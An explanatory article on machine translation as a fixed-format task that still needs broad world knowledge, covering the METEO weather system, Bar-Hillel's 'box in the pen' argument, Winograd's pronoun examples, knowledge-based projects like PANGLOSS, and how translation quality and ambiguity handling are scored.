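# Machine translation as a narrow AI service that needs broad world knowledge

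## In what sense is machine translation a narrow task?

Machine translation is the use of a computer to turn a text in one human language (the source text) into a text in another (the target text). Research began in the late 1940s, and the methods have gone through four generations since. The first systems followed hand-written rules. The program that IBM and Georgetown University showed to the press in January 1954 had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, according to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Statistical systems, which Knight explains for beginners in *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation*, used documents that already existed in both languages to work out which words tend to correspond and which word orders are likely. Neural machine translation trains a neural network on pairs of source and target texts. Large language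 models, which learn to predict text of all kinds, translate as one ability among many. By 2024 they were so prominent that Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024) "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups run their systems on the same new texts and compare results.

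From the outside, all four generations do the same job, and it looks bounded, which is why translation comes up in discussions of AI services. An AI service is an AI system that performs a stated kind of task on request and delivers a result. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could take the form of many such services instead of a single agent with its own goals, and uses translation as an example of a service that could have broad knowledge and stay safe. Drexler describes a translator as a function from string to string, where a string is any sequence of characters. The request ends when the system returns the translated text, so a system that translates a letter does not also send it or follow up for a reply.

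A general language model has to be told to produce only a translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes the instructions for one such system. They describe the model as a professional translator and require it to output only the translation, with no explanations. The request then repeats this requirement, specifying one translation on the first line and nothing after it.

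A task is usually called narrow when it has a fixed kind of input and output, and translation fits that definition. A fixed format doesn't imply that the inputs come from a small range, or that a system needs only a small range of knowledge to handle them, though the word "narrow" tends to suggest both. Long multiplication has a fixed format, and a single procedure solves every case. Answering any question in one word has a tighter format than translation, yet almost any fact could be useful for it. Long multiplication and one-word question answering differ in instance variation, which is how much the cases of a task differ in what it takes to solve them.

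For translation, the knowledge at issue is world knowledge: facts about things, people and customs that the text does not state and that are not part of the grammar and vocabulary of either language. Knight's example is the sentence "John saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". A reader knows that John was the one in the air, because canyons do not fly, and no grammar book contains that fact. (Knight adds that a word-for-word Spanish version comes out acceptable anyway. A translator can sometimes pass an ambiguity along without resolving it.)

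### METEO

The best-known case of translation with a small range of inputs is METEO, a system that turned English weather bulletins into French for the Canadian government. Kittredge (1981) recalls in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that by 1973 its builders, the TAUM group at the Université de Montréal, had a much larger experimental system that could handle most of the complexities of English sentences. But its grammar was still incomplete, and already so big that no machine could hold the whole program in working memory. So the group looked for a kind of text with fewer words, fewer meanings per word and fewer constructions. A government translator had suggested weather forecasts, which were so repetitive that they bored their translators. METEO went into regular service on 25 May 1977.

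*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) describes how the program translates a bulletin. The program first uses a code in the heading to select bulletins of a type it can handle. It expands abbreviations, processes place names, dates and temperatures, and looks up each remaining word in a dictionary that gives the French equivalent, the word class and a label for the kind of meaning. "Rain", "snow" and "sunny" all carry the label "atmospheric condition". The program then tries to match the words to a pattern in its grammar. According to Kittredge, nearly every sentence belongs to one of five types, depending on whether it concerns the state of the sky, the wind, the temperature and so on. The most important type consists of an atmospheric condition, optionally followed by a change in that condition, a place and a time, as in "Fog along the coast this evening". If the words fit, the program builds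 a tree that records how they are related, and a last set of rules puts the French words in order and makes the adjectives agree.

METEO rejects a whole sentence and sends it to a human translator's screen if even one word is missing from its dictionary or a construction is ambiguous. Misspellings and bad formatting in the original caused most rejections. Thouin reports that about 11,000 of the 18,000 words the translation office handled each day went to METEO, which translated some 80% of them without human help. (Kittredge gives a daily load of 30,000 words, but Macklovitch (1984) also puts it at just over 11,000.) Boitet (1989) calls systems of this sort "partial" because their designers mark off a subset of a language, and the program translates what falls inside the subset and rejects the rest.

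METEO did not attempt general synopses or ice warnings, and it could not handle bulletins in which the forecaster dropped the telegraphic style because the weather had turned dangerous. Kittredge quotes a bulletin from Winnipeg that began "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout", an ordinary English sentence with an ordinary verb, which the grammar could not analyse. Kittredge thought that such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text and that covering them would have enlarged the program greatly with no guarantee of quality, so it made more sense to leave them to a person. That seems right as engineering. It also means that METEO could do without broad knowledge partly because a human translator supplied it for the sentences the program could not handle.

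Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) later measured how little the inputs varied. For *From the Real World to Real Words*, they collected more than four million pairs of English and French sentences from two years of Canadian forecasts and found a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words. In a separate sample of forecasts, 83% of the sentences had already appeared word for word in the main collection, so a program could do most of this job by looking up earlier translations.

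METEO was so closely fitted to Canadian forecasts that its developers could not simply transfer it to American ones, which differed too much, when the US National Weather Service wanted French forecasts for the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, describe the replacement, METEO 96, which went through nine versions of its linguistic model for a sixteen-day event. One forecaster habitually wrote "tommorrow", and others shortened "Georgia Horse Park" to "Horse Park" and then to "GHP". Chandioux and Grimaila were proud of the result but still concluded that a dedicated system of this kind does not suit most translation work.

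### Small range of inputs, larger range of knowledge

METEO is narrow in all three ways, but the three need not go together, as the TAUM group's next project shows. AVIATION was a prototype for translating aircraft maintenance manuals, also from English into French and also limited to one specialised kind of text, though a far more complicated one. Kittredge explains that if the object of the verb "replace" is a part that mechanics routinely swap for a new one, the French is *remplacer*; otherwise it is *remettre en place*, to put back. The program therefore needs information about aircraft, such as that a filter is an easily replaceable part and a wing is not. The builders had to enter this and a great many other facts in the dictionary by hand. In an independent test, the system produced a translation for only somewhat more than half of the units of text, and machine translation plus human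 revision cost over 18 cents a word, against 14.5 cents for a human translation with revision.

Even translating weather forecasts takes more knowledge than it seems to when the readers are more varied. The US National Weather Service now uses a neural translation system that the company LILT adapts to forecasts. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's Spanish output was an estimated 65% match for what human editors wanted before adaptation, 95% after training on past bulletins, and 99% a year later. Restricting the inputs therefore still helps. But the training material came from forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, who wrote *tronada* for "thunderstorm". When the project polled bilingual staff of other backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognise the word, and the system switched to *tormenta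 eléctrica*. The problem is partly one of vocabulary, but the right word also depends on which Spanish speakers will read the bulletin, and the English text doesn't indicate that.

Yoksoulian (2026) describes a worse failure, from before the AI program, in a town where many people spoke only Spanish. The only Spanish-language radio station broadcast a literal translation of the official warning, but it did not convey the message because the English word "warning" has no Spanish equivalent.

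A service that accepts any text is in a different position from all of these, because it has no list of admissible sentences and no translator to handle the ones it rejects. If a text depends on a fact the system lacks, the translation will be wrong. The main task at WMT26 (2026) gives an idea of what such a service now has to handle. It has 23 language pairs, including English into Northern Sámi and into Ligurian, and its planned material includes news, social media conversations and transcripts of speech. Systems also have to follow instructions, such as using a glossary, turning slang into formal prose, keeping a file's formatting intact, or matching the enthusiasm of a writer's "yuhuuuuuu".

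Describing the task as "string to string" is now a slight simplification, because some WMT26 texts come with a screenshot of the original web page, and for speech, human assessors judge the translation against the video. The system still returns only a translation, but the subject matter is no longer limited.

### How translations are scored

A fixed format does not determine what counts as a good output either. Drexler points out that developers of translation systems never write a formal specification of what it means to translate a language. They rely on examples and scores, and there are three main ways to get a score.

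The cheapest way to evaluate a translation is to compare it with a reference translation. A person translates the test text in advance, and a program measures how far the system's version overlaps with it. The BLEU score, for example, reflects how many of the short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference. But a good translation may use different words from the reference, which is a problem even with weather forecasts. Langlais and colleagues tested a method that simply retrieved the closest old sentence and its translation. Its output differed from the reference in almost 24% of sentences, a surprisingly high figure for such repetitive material. This was partly because, for 7.2% of the sentences, the reference was not that sentence's usual translation in the forecasters' own archive. References have become optional at WMT26, and its task on automatic scoring specifies that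 any references consist of machine output that people have corrected, or that people or programs have selected.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the source text and its translation and gives a score, often without a reference translation. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy (whether the meaning comes across) separately from fluency (whether the translation reads naturally). The report's reason for using an LLM judge is that older automatic measures no longer agree well with human assessors. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues find in *CompactQE* that smaller models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, also rank translation systems much as people do.

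LLM judges have preferences that are not always clear. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked human translators alongside machines. Translators who corrected machine output came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while those who worked from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may mark down the freer choices people make without a machine draft. FACET's developers could not tell which without human scores. Automatic evaluation can also become circular, since a system can produce several drafts and use an automatic measure to pick the one it submits. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that do this, and treats the later human ranking as definitive.

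Human assessors therefore remain the standard. Under WMT's method, they mark where each error occurs, grade it as minor or major, and then give the translation an overall score. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a version in which assessors see several translations of one document side by side and score each from 0 to 100%. A score of 85% or more means the meaning is complete and the text needs little or no proofreading; 20% or less means the text has to be retranslated from scratch. People disagree a good deal even with these guidelines. In the main English-to-Japanese trial, two professional translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and one translator's scores for the same translation on two occasions differed by 8 to 14. Averages over many documents can still separate systems, but readers can infer very little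 about any single text from a gap of two or three points.

The WMT26 evaluation is large enough for such averages. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 scored items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, with the errors split almost evenly between major and minor. The data include a field for error type, but it is always empty, so the marks alone cannot show how many errors came from bad grammar or clumsy phrasing and how many came from a system lacking some fact about the world.

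## Why did Bar-Hillel say a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia?

METEO could leave awkward sentences to a human translator. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that any system for ordinary texts would have to do the same, because some very simple sentences are ambiguous to anyone who does not know certain facts about the world. To translate them all without human help, a machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.

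Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In June 1952 he was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) was still fairly hopeful. He thought a machine could not translate a novel but might do part of the work on a scientific paper, because scientists write so that their readers need to know almost nothing about the author's life or culture. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on the problem full time, and one group at Georgetown University expected fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian in the near future. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey that includes the demonstration as an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960) called that goal unattainable "not only in the near future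 but altogether". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Weaver's window

The appendix disputes an idea that had helped start the field. In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum sent to some two hundred acquaintances, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested how a computer might handle words with several meanings. Someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole widens to show N words on either side, and N is large enough, Weaver wrote, the reader can decide. He thought this was clearly true in principle, since anyone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means, provided the book is written well enough to communicate at all. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning in a tolerable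 share of cases. Weaver guessed that it might be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject and very low for chemistry or engineering.

In 1950, Abraham Kaplan tested how much context people need to interpret an ambiguous word. Ide and Véronis (1998) recount in *Word Sense Disambiguation* that he showed ambiguous words to seven translators, sometimes in their original context and sometimes with only one or two words on either side. With two words on either side, the translators did about as well as with the entire sentence. But they could draw on everything they already knew to interpret those few words, so the result doesn't show that a machine with a small memory could do the same.

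Bar-Hillel made the same objection to Weaver. The person reading the book through Weaver's mask is intelligent, and the author wrote for intelligent readers. Even if that person can work out a word's meaning from the words around it, a computer might not be able to, however many of those words it has.

### The box in the pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen", and ends with John very happy. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a thing to write with and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice, but a translator into most target languages has to choose between the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the right meaning.

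Bar-Hillel explained that readers rely on the relative size of things. A toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, points out that readers must also reason that an object inside another is normally the smaller of the two. The sizes and the rule about containers are both world knowledge. The conclusion is very probable but not certain, because the sentence could come from a fairy tale in which boxes fit into writing pens.

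The example is imperfect because the story contains the words "toy" and "Little John", and a program that only counted which words tend to occur near each other might choose the playpen on that basis, without any information about size. Bar-Hillel gives a better example almost in passing, with two sentences that contain exactly the same words. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is for writing, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", it is an enclosure.

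He used that pair of sentences to criticize a then-popular method that relied on a thesaurus. Ide and Véronis describe a version by Margaret Masterman, who tried to translate Virgil's *Georgics* by machine. She looked up the possible English equivalents of each Latin word, found the headings under which *Roget's Thesaurus* lists them, and chose the equivalents whose headings also came up for other words in the sentence. A method like this links "pen" with "inkstand" because both relate to writing, so it chooses the writing pen in both sentences. Grammar can show which object contains the other, but a reader still has to know that inkstands do not fit inside writing pens.

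### The example as a calculation

The reader's choice can also be expressed as a probability calculation, here with invented numbers. Suppose "pen" means a writing pen in 90% of its uses and an enclosure in the other 10%. Suppose also that the chance of meeting the sentence "The box was in the pen" is 0.001 if the writer means a writing pen and 0.2 if the writer means an enclosure. (Both values are far too high for any particular sentence, but only the ratio between them matters.) Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each meaning is the product of its two numbers divided by the sum of both products.

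| Meaning of "pen" | Share of all uses | Chance of the sentence, given this meaning | Product | Probability after reading the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing pen | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | about 4% |
| Enclosure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 96% |

Knowledge about sizes enters the calculation only through the values 0.001 and 0.2. A program without that knowledge has no basis for giving the sentence a different chance under each meaning. If it uses the same value for both, the value cancels out, and the probability of the writing pen returns to 90%. The program would then choose the wrong meaning here, even though the same choice would be right for most uses of "pen". The knowledge can be quite rough, though, because the enclosure comes out ahead whenever the sentence is more than nine times as likely with an enclosure as with a writing pen, and in the table it is 200 times as likely.

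Calculations of this kind are nearly as old as Bar-Hillel's paper. Ide and Véronis report that Madhu and Lytle, in 1965, worked out how often each meaning of a word occurs in texts from different fields, applied a Bayesian formula, and chose the right meaning about 90% of the time. Anyone with enough text can count how often "pen" means an enclosure. Counting does not work so well for the chance of a whole sentence, because most sentences have never occurred before. A program has to estimate that chance from general knowledge, such as how big things usually are, and the programmer still has to find a source for that knowledge.

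### Why an encyclopedia?

When Bar-Hillel put the example to colleagues, they first asked why one could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this meant giving it a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" and hardly worth discussing. He does not spell out how the argument gets from the size of a toy box to a universal encyclopedia, but the steps are easy to supply. A programmer can add a rule about boxes and pens, but the next text will depend on some other fact that the rule does not cover. Bar-Hillel had ruled out such one-off fixes at the start for this reason. Since nobody can say in advance which facts a text on an arbitrary subject will depend on, the machine would need to have all of them ready.

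He went on to argue that the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. If you know that there are exactly eight chairs in a room, you also know that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. You infer each of these facts at once, and only when you need it. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine that made the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when an intelligent person would. The main difficulty seems to be choosing which inferences to make, since a machine could never finish deriving everything that follows from the eight chairs, but might miss a fact the translation depended on if it derived nothing.

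Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur. There might be none on a page, or even in a whole scientific article. He thought their frequency did not matter, because as long as they turn up sometimes, anyone who promises the quality of a human translator will have to employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. Macklovitch calls this part of the argument "logically impeccable", since a system that needs a person for even one word is not fully automatic.

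The frequency of sentences like the one about the pen seems to matter, and it is something to measure. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and he granted that translators make mistakes and that a machine would avoid some of them. If such sentences are rare enough, a machine could get every one of them wrong and still make no more errors overall than a person does.

Bar-Hillel had a better reason for wanting a post-editor: readers may not notice the errors. Some groups proposed that the machine print the most frequent translation of any word it could not resolve, giving a smooth text that would be about "95%" correct. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because a reader would have no warning that a fluent sentence was wrong and might act on it. He preferred a machine that printed several possible translations and let the post-editor choose.

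Bar-Hillel also warned against taking early progress as a sign that the problem was almost solved. By his estimate, a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have more than one English translation, has a few tens of thousands of possible combinations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three translations each, about eighty combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of them, so its developers may feel that they have almost finished. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy". The remaining 20% of the work takes many times the effort that went into the first 80%, and he believed that a few percent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did.

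Ide and Véronis write that Bar-Hillel's argument laid the groundwork for the ALPAC report of 1966, which most historians blame for ending most machine translation research in that decade.

### Building part of the encyclopedia

Some researchers later tried to build the encyclopedia, or at least enough of it to be useful. In knowledge-based translation, a program converts the source sentence into a language-independent representation of its meaning, then uses that to produce the target sentence. To choose between possible meanings, it consults an ontology, a structured catalogue that records what kind of thing each concept is and which concepts can sensibly go together. A program with the right entries could reject a box inside a writing pen as implausible.

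According to *Filling Knowledge Gaps in a Broad-Coverage Machine Translation System*, the method produced high-quality translations where developers had a detailed model of the subject, a limited vocabulary and control over the grammar of the source texts, as with manuals for heavy equipment. Without these conditions, the programs ran into "knowledge gaps", points where they needed a fact that nobody had entered.

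PANGLOSS, a Spanish-to-English project shared by three American research centres, tried to extend machine translation to newspaper text. Knight and Luk's *Building a Large-Scale Knowledge Base for Machine Translation* describes its ontology of about 70,000 common objects, processes, qualities and relations. Earlier knowledge bases were built by hand. The PANGLOSS team built the most abstract layer, about 400 items, that way, but produced most of the rest by merging existing dictionaries with partly automatic methods. One program matched word meanings across two dictionaries by comparing definitions. For example, each dictionary lists two nouns spelled "batter", and the program paired the ones whose definitions both mention flour and a mixture. It was right about 75% of the time for words with two meanings in each dictionary, and 47% of the time for words with more than five.

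A different program, which compared the dictionaries' hierarchies of concepts, was right about 96% of the time. It wrongly matched a river bank with a financial institution because a hierarchy extracted automatically from one dictionary had placed savings banks under river banks. People had to check the matches, and spotting a mistake like that takes world knowledge. Even a perfect merger would have left out a good deal, since these dictionaries mainly supplied definitions, synonyms and categories. For example, an entry could classify a playpen as an enclosure without including whether a toy box would fit in it.

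Frederking, Nirenburg and colleagues (1994) report in *Integrating Translations from Multiple Sources within the Pangloss Mark III Machine Translation* that the first version of Pangloss, which was purely knowledge-based, did poorly in an official evaluation in the summer of 1992. The team then built a stopgap from ordinary dictionaries and lists of phrases, which they planned to replace once the knowledge-based system was ready. The stopgap scored better. They eventually kept both, added a third program that reused old translations, and combined the best pieces from all three.

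In *Three Heads are Better than One*, Frederking and Nirenburg counted the keystrokes needed to turn each program's translation of one 2,060-character passage into a reference translation. The knowledge-based program's version needed 1,883, a word-for-word dictionary lookup 1,829, and the combined system 1,716. Even a human translator's version needed 1,542, so the test largely penalised different wording, and they were not satisfied with it. On this crude count of a single passage, the knowledge-based program had no visible advantage over dictionary lookup.

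Knoblock (1996), in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*, collected the views of four researchers, including two who had worked on PANGLOSS. One of them, Eduard Hovy, blamed much of PANGLOSS's trouble on how slowly people write entries by hand. A system needs at least 120,000 words to cover a significant portion of English or Spanish, and a person can write only a handful of detailed entries in an hour. ARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the project for three years and kept raising its demands, from a limited subject to any newspaper text. The team responded by putting less information into each entry and having machines gather the entries, which sacrificed some of the depth the method was meant to provide.

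Sergei Nirenburg, the other PANGLOSS researcher, objected that regular evaluations disadvantage any approach that takes a long time to mature. His objection has some merit. Yorick Wilks, also writing in Knoblock's collection, noted that the best system on unseen text was still Systran, an old commercial program whose developers had spent thirty years coding knowledge into it by hand. But Wilks also thought that artificial intelligence researchers had promised large knowledge bases and delivered only persuasive examples, such as "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", where everyone understands that "several" refers to the women.

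### Is translation "AI-complete"?

Researchers later described word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in its context, as "AI-complete." Ide and Véronis, who report this description, explain that one can solve an AI-complete problem only by first solving all the difficult problems in artificial intelligence, such as how to represent common sense and encyclopedic knowledge. They cite Bar-Hillel's pen example as the classic illustration. The term does not come from Bar-Hillel, and Ide and Véronis do not apply it to translation as a whole.

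A translator has to decide which meaning a word has only if the target language has different words for those meanings. Bar-Hillel noted that his problem would disappear if the target language had a single word for playpens and writing pens, which is unlikely. But most language pairs have plenty of words that do require a choice, so this does not make translation much easier.

The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, because each problem can be converted into any other. Nobody has shown anything comparable for translation, so calling it AI-complete is a judgement about how hard it is.

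There is a decent argument that a translator cannot dismiss any area of knowledge as irrelevant, because for almost any fact, a writer can construct an ambiguous sentence whose translation depends on it. But this is a weaker claim than saying that translation requires solving "all the difficult problems in artificial intelligence", which involve much more than knowledge. To translate the sentence about the pen, a system has to know roughly how big boxes are, but it does not have to recognise a box in a photograph or plan how to get one out of a playpen.

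### Needing the knowledge and acquiring it

Bar-Hillel's conclusion depends on the premises that good translation of unrestricted text needs world knowledge and that no program could acquire that knowledge. People often accept or reject the two together, but one has much stronger support than the other.

The two inkstand sentences are enough to show that translation requires world knowledge, and Macklovitch wrote in 1995 that everyone in the field accepted this. It does not follow that the knowledge has to be universal, because Bar-Hillel's standard was human translators, who do not know everything either. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, agrees with him that a complete database of world knowledge is unattainable, but argues that an incomplete one can still be useful.

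His case that no program could acquire the knowledge is much weaker. The example of the chairs proves that nobody can store every fact as a separate entry, but a finite program could still produce the facts on demand, as a pocket calculator does for sums it has never stored. Getting a machine to draw the right inference at the right moment is a real problem, but Bar-Hillel's evidence that it was insoluble was that nobody had yet proposed a solution. That was a good reason not to expect a working system within a few years, but it was not enough to rule out every "imaginable" program.

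Bar-Hillel wavered on how strong his claim was. In the appendix he mostly limits it to the foreseeable future, but in the survey the appendix belongs to he says "altogether". Macklovitch shows that by 1962 he was writing that machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts, which he had been hopeful about in 1954. Yet Nirenburg quotes another essay in which Bar-Hillel wrote that machines of the time had no "semantic organ" but that this might change before long.

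He also assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge. PANGLOSS supports him to the extent that supplying it by hand, or from dictionaries, was too slow. The project is little evidence about programs that learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, as large language models later did. If such a program translates both inkstand sentences correctly, that is evidence against Bar-Hillel's view of what machines can acquire, but not evidence that the knowledge was unnecessary. A correct translation of the toy box story is weaker evidence, because the word "toy" might have been enough.

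## What must a translator know to settle ambiguous words and pronouns?

A translator faces Bar-Hillel's problem with the pen whenever the target language requires a detail that the source text leaves open. In English, "it" can refer to a bat, a table or a bicycle. German uses *sie*, *er* and *es* respectively, because the pronoun depends on the grammatical gender of the noun it replaces. The translator therefore has to work out which noun "it" refers to. If the grammar of the sentence does not settle this, the translator may need information from elsewhere in the document or knowledge of the world. Sometimes neither is enough, and the translator has to guess or ask.

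### Winograd's councilmen

The best-known example of a pronoun that depends on world knowledge comes from Winograd's (1971) doctoral thesis about a program that could discuss toy blocks in English. The thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, argues that early translation projects all failed because the computer "didn't know what it was talking about". Two of its example sentences both begin "The city councilmen refused to give the women a permit for a demonstration". One continues "because they feared violence", and the other continues "because they advocated revolution".

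A French translator has to write *ils* where "they" means the councilmen, who feared violence, and *elles* where it means the women, who advocated revolution. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, because "they" is the subject of a past-tense verb in both sentences and could refer to either group. Winograd explains that a computer would need to know that councilmen usually stand for law and order and are hardly likely to be revolutionaries. It would also have to connect this with the refusal, since people who issue permits may refuse one because of their own fears or because of what the applicants want.

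The translator cannot leave the reader to figure out who "they" are, as the English writer did. If the translator picks the wrong pronoun, the French sentence clearly means that the women were afraid of violence, and a French reader has no reason to doubt it.

In the version Winograd published in 1972, which people usually quote, the councilmen refuse "the demonstrators" a permit, and the second ending is "advocated violence". That version still works as a puzzle in English, but it is of little use as an example for French translation. The usual French word for demonstrators, *manifestants*, is masculine, like the word for councilmen, so "they" would be *ils* in both sentences.

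Winograd also gives an easier pair, "A message was delivered by the next visitor" and "A message was delivered by the next day". If the target language has no passive, the translator has to make the visitor the subject of the first sentence and find some other subject for the second. Winograd thinks the translator only needs to know what the words mean to do this, since visitors are people who can deliver messages and days are not. The sentence about the councilmen requires more knowledge, because a dictionary would not normally mention councilmen's politics.

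### Where the missing fact is

Translating a word with several senses often requires knowing facts about the world. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "Bark the roof of a hut" in *DiBiMT*, a test of how systems translate ambiguous words. As a verb, "bark" can mean to make a noise like a dog, to strip the bark from something, or to cover something with bark, and Italian needs a different verb for each. The right translation begins *Rivestire il tetto*, "cover the roof", but when Martelli and colleagues tried ChatGPT in February 2023, it produced *Sbucciare la corteccia*, "peel the bark". A translator must already know that people sometimes roof huts with bark, and that a roof has no bark to peel unless someone has put it there, because the phrase includes neither fact.

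The rest of the document can overturn what world knowledge suggests. A reader of "The pen was in the box" normally thinks of a writing pen. The Translation Research Group's *Machine Translation* (2001) points out that the same sentence might describe a family with small children moving house, where the pen is probably a playpen. In a spy story about miniature boxes of secrets, the box could be inside a writing pen. The translator still needs to know things about the world, such as that families pack their belongings in boxes when they move, but has to combine that knowledge with the story.

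English often doesn't mark a person's gender. To translate "My doctor called this morning" into German, the translator has to choose between *Arzt*, a male doctor, and *Ärztin*, a female one. If the next sentence begins with "She", the document settles the choice. If an article from 2010 mentions "the German chancellor", a French translator who knows that the chancellor was Angela Merkel can write *la chancelière*. But if the doctor is a private person whom the text never mentions again, general knowledge can't settle the choice. *Arzt* might be the better guess if most doctors in that country are men, but it could still be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) points out that if nothing resolves the ambiguity, a system that gives only one translation has to rely on a bias.

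Japanese and Chinese writers can leave out the subject of a sentence. The Japanese message *Isha ni denwa shita. Netsu ga sagaranai kara* literally means "Called the doctor. Because fever doesn't go down." An English translator has to say who called and normally whose fever it is. World knowledge rules out the doctor as the one with the fever, because people don't call a doctor about the doctor's own illness. The caller is probably the writer, unless an earlier message was about somebody else. The fever could be the writer's or a child's, and if the earlier messages don't mention anyone being ill, the translator can't know. The translator can avoid specifying whose fever it is by writing "The fever isn't going down," but not every sentence can be translated this way.

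A translator into French must also choose between formal and informal "you". "Are you coming tomorrow?" becomes *Tu viens demain ?* when said to a friend and *Vous venez demain ?* when said to a stranger. A greeting in the document, such as "Dear Professor Martin", may show which form to use. Otherwise the translator can rely on custom, since French adults generally say *tu* to children and *vous* to police officers. But two colleagues who speak English to each other have never had to choose, so there may be no correct form to discover. The translator must then decide what they would say if they spoke French, or ask the client which form to use.

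A human translator can ask the client what an ambiguous sentence means, but a system that must return only a translation has to guess, and the reader may never learn that it did. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models translated each ambiguous Chinese sentence 50 times and tended to settle on the most common reading. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, varied their translations more than models trained further to follow instructions. The further training seems to make a model settle on one reading more consistently without giving it any more information about what the writer meant.

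### How a contrastive test works

General scores change little when a system gets these choices right, because each choice usually affects only a word or two. In 2018, for example, an improved English-to-German system gained 1.2 points on one set of news articles and 0.4 on another in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. But its accuracy on a test made only of difficult pronouns rose from 44% to 60%.

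*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) introduced ContraPro, a test built from film subtitles. One item has the English sentence "It could get tangled in your hair", and the sentence before it shows that "it" is a bat. The German word for "bat", *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the right translation begins with *Sie*. The test adds two wrong translations that differ only in beginning with *Er* or *Es*. All three are good German, and only the context shows which is right.

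The system does not have to translate anything. A neural translation system chooses each word by giving every possible next word a probability, so a program can also use it to work out the probability of a finished translation:

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

The program does this for all the versions, and the system passes the item if it gives the correct version the highest probability. If it gives the correct version, with *Sie*, a probability of one in a million and the version with *Es* two in a million, it fails. Random guessing would score about 33% with three versions and 50% with two.

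Müller and colleagues note that a pass doesn't prove that the system would translate the sentence correctly on its own. It might produce a fourth version that the test didn't include, which could be worse or could neatly avoid the problem. The test also gives the system a correct German translation of the preceding sentences, whereas in ordinary use it has to rely on its own translation, including any mistakes.

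### What the scores show

ContraPro has 12,000 items, 4,000 for each German pronoun. Systems in 2018 usually translated one sentence at a time, and the first system Müller and colleagues tried was right in 85% of cases where the answer was *es* but only 17% where it was *er*. In its training data, "it" corresponded to *es* about six times as often as to *er*. The system had largely learned to use the most common pronoun, which is reasonable without access to the previous sentence. The best system, which had access to one preceding sentence in both languages, reached the 60% mentioned above.

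Language models much smaller than today's leading ones now do considerably better. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested four open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The table shows the percentage of items each model got right on ContraPro and on tests of formality, where the critical word reflects how politely one person addresses another.

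| Model | German pronouns | Formality, German | Formality, French | Formality, Polish | Formality, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.9 | 85.9 | 91.3 | 53.4 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73.4 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 45.4 | 78.2 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 84.8 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 70.2 | 84.0 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 87.8 | 90.9 | 65.9 | 56.1 | 61.4 |

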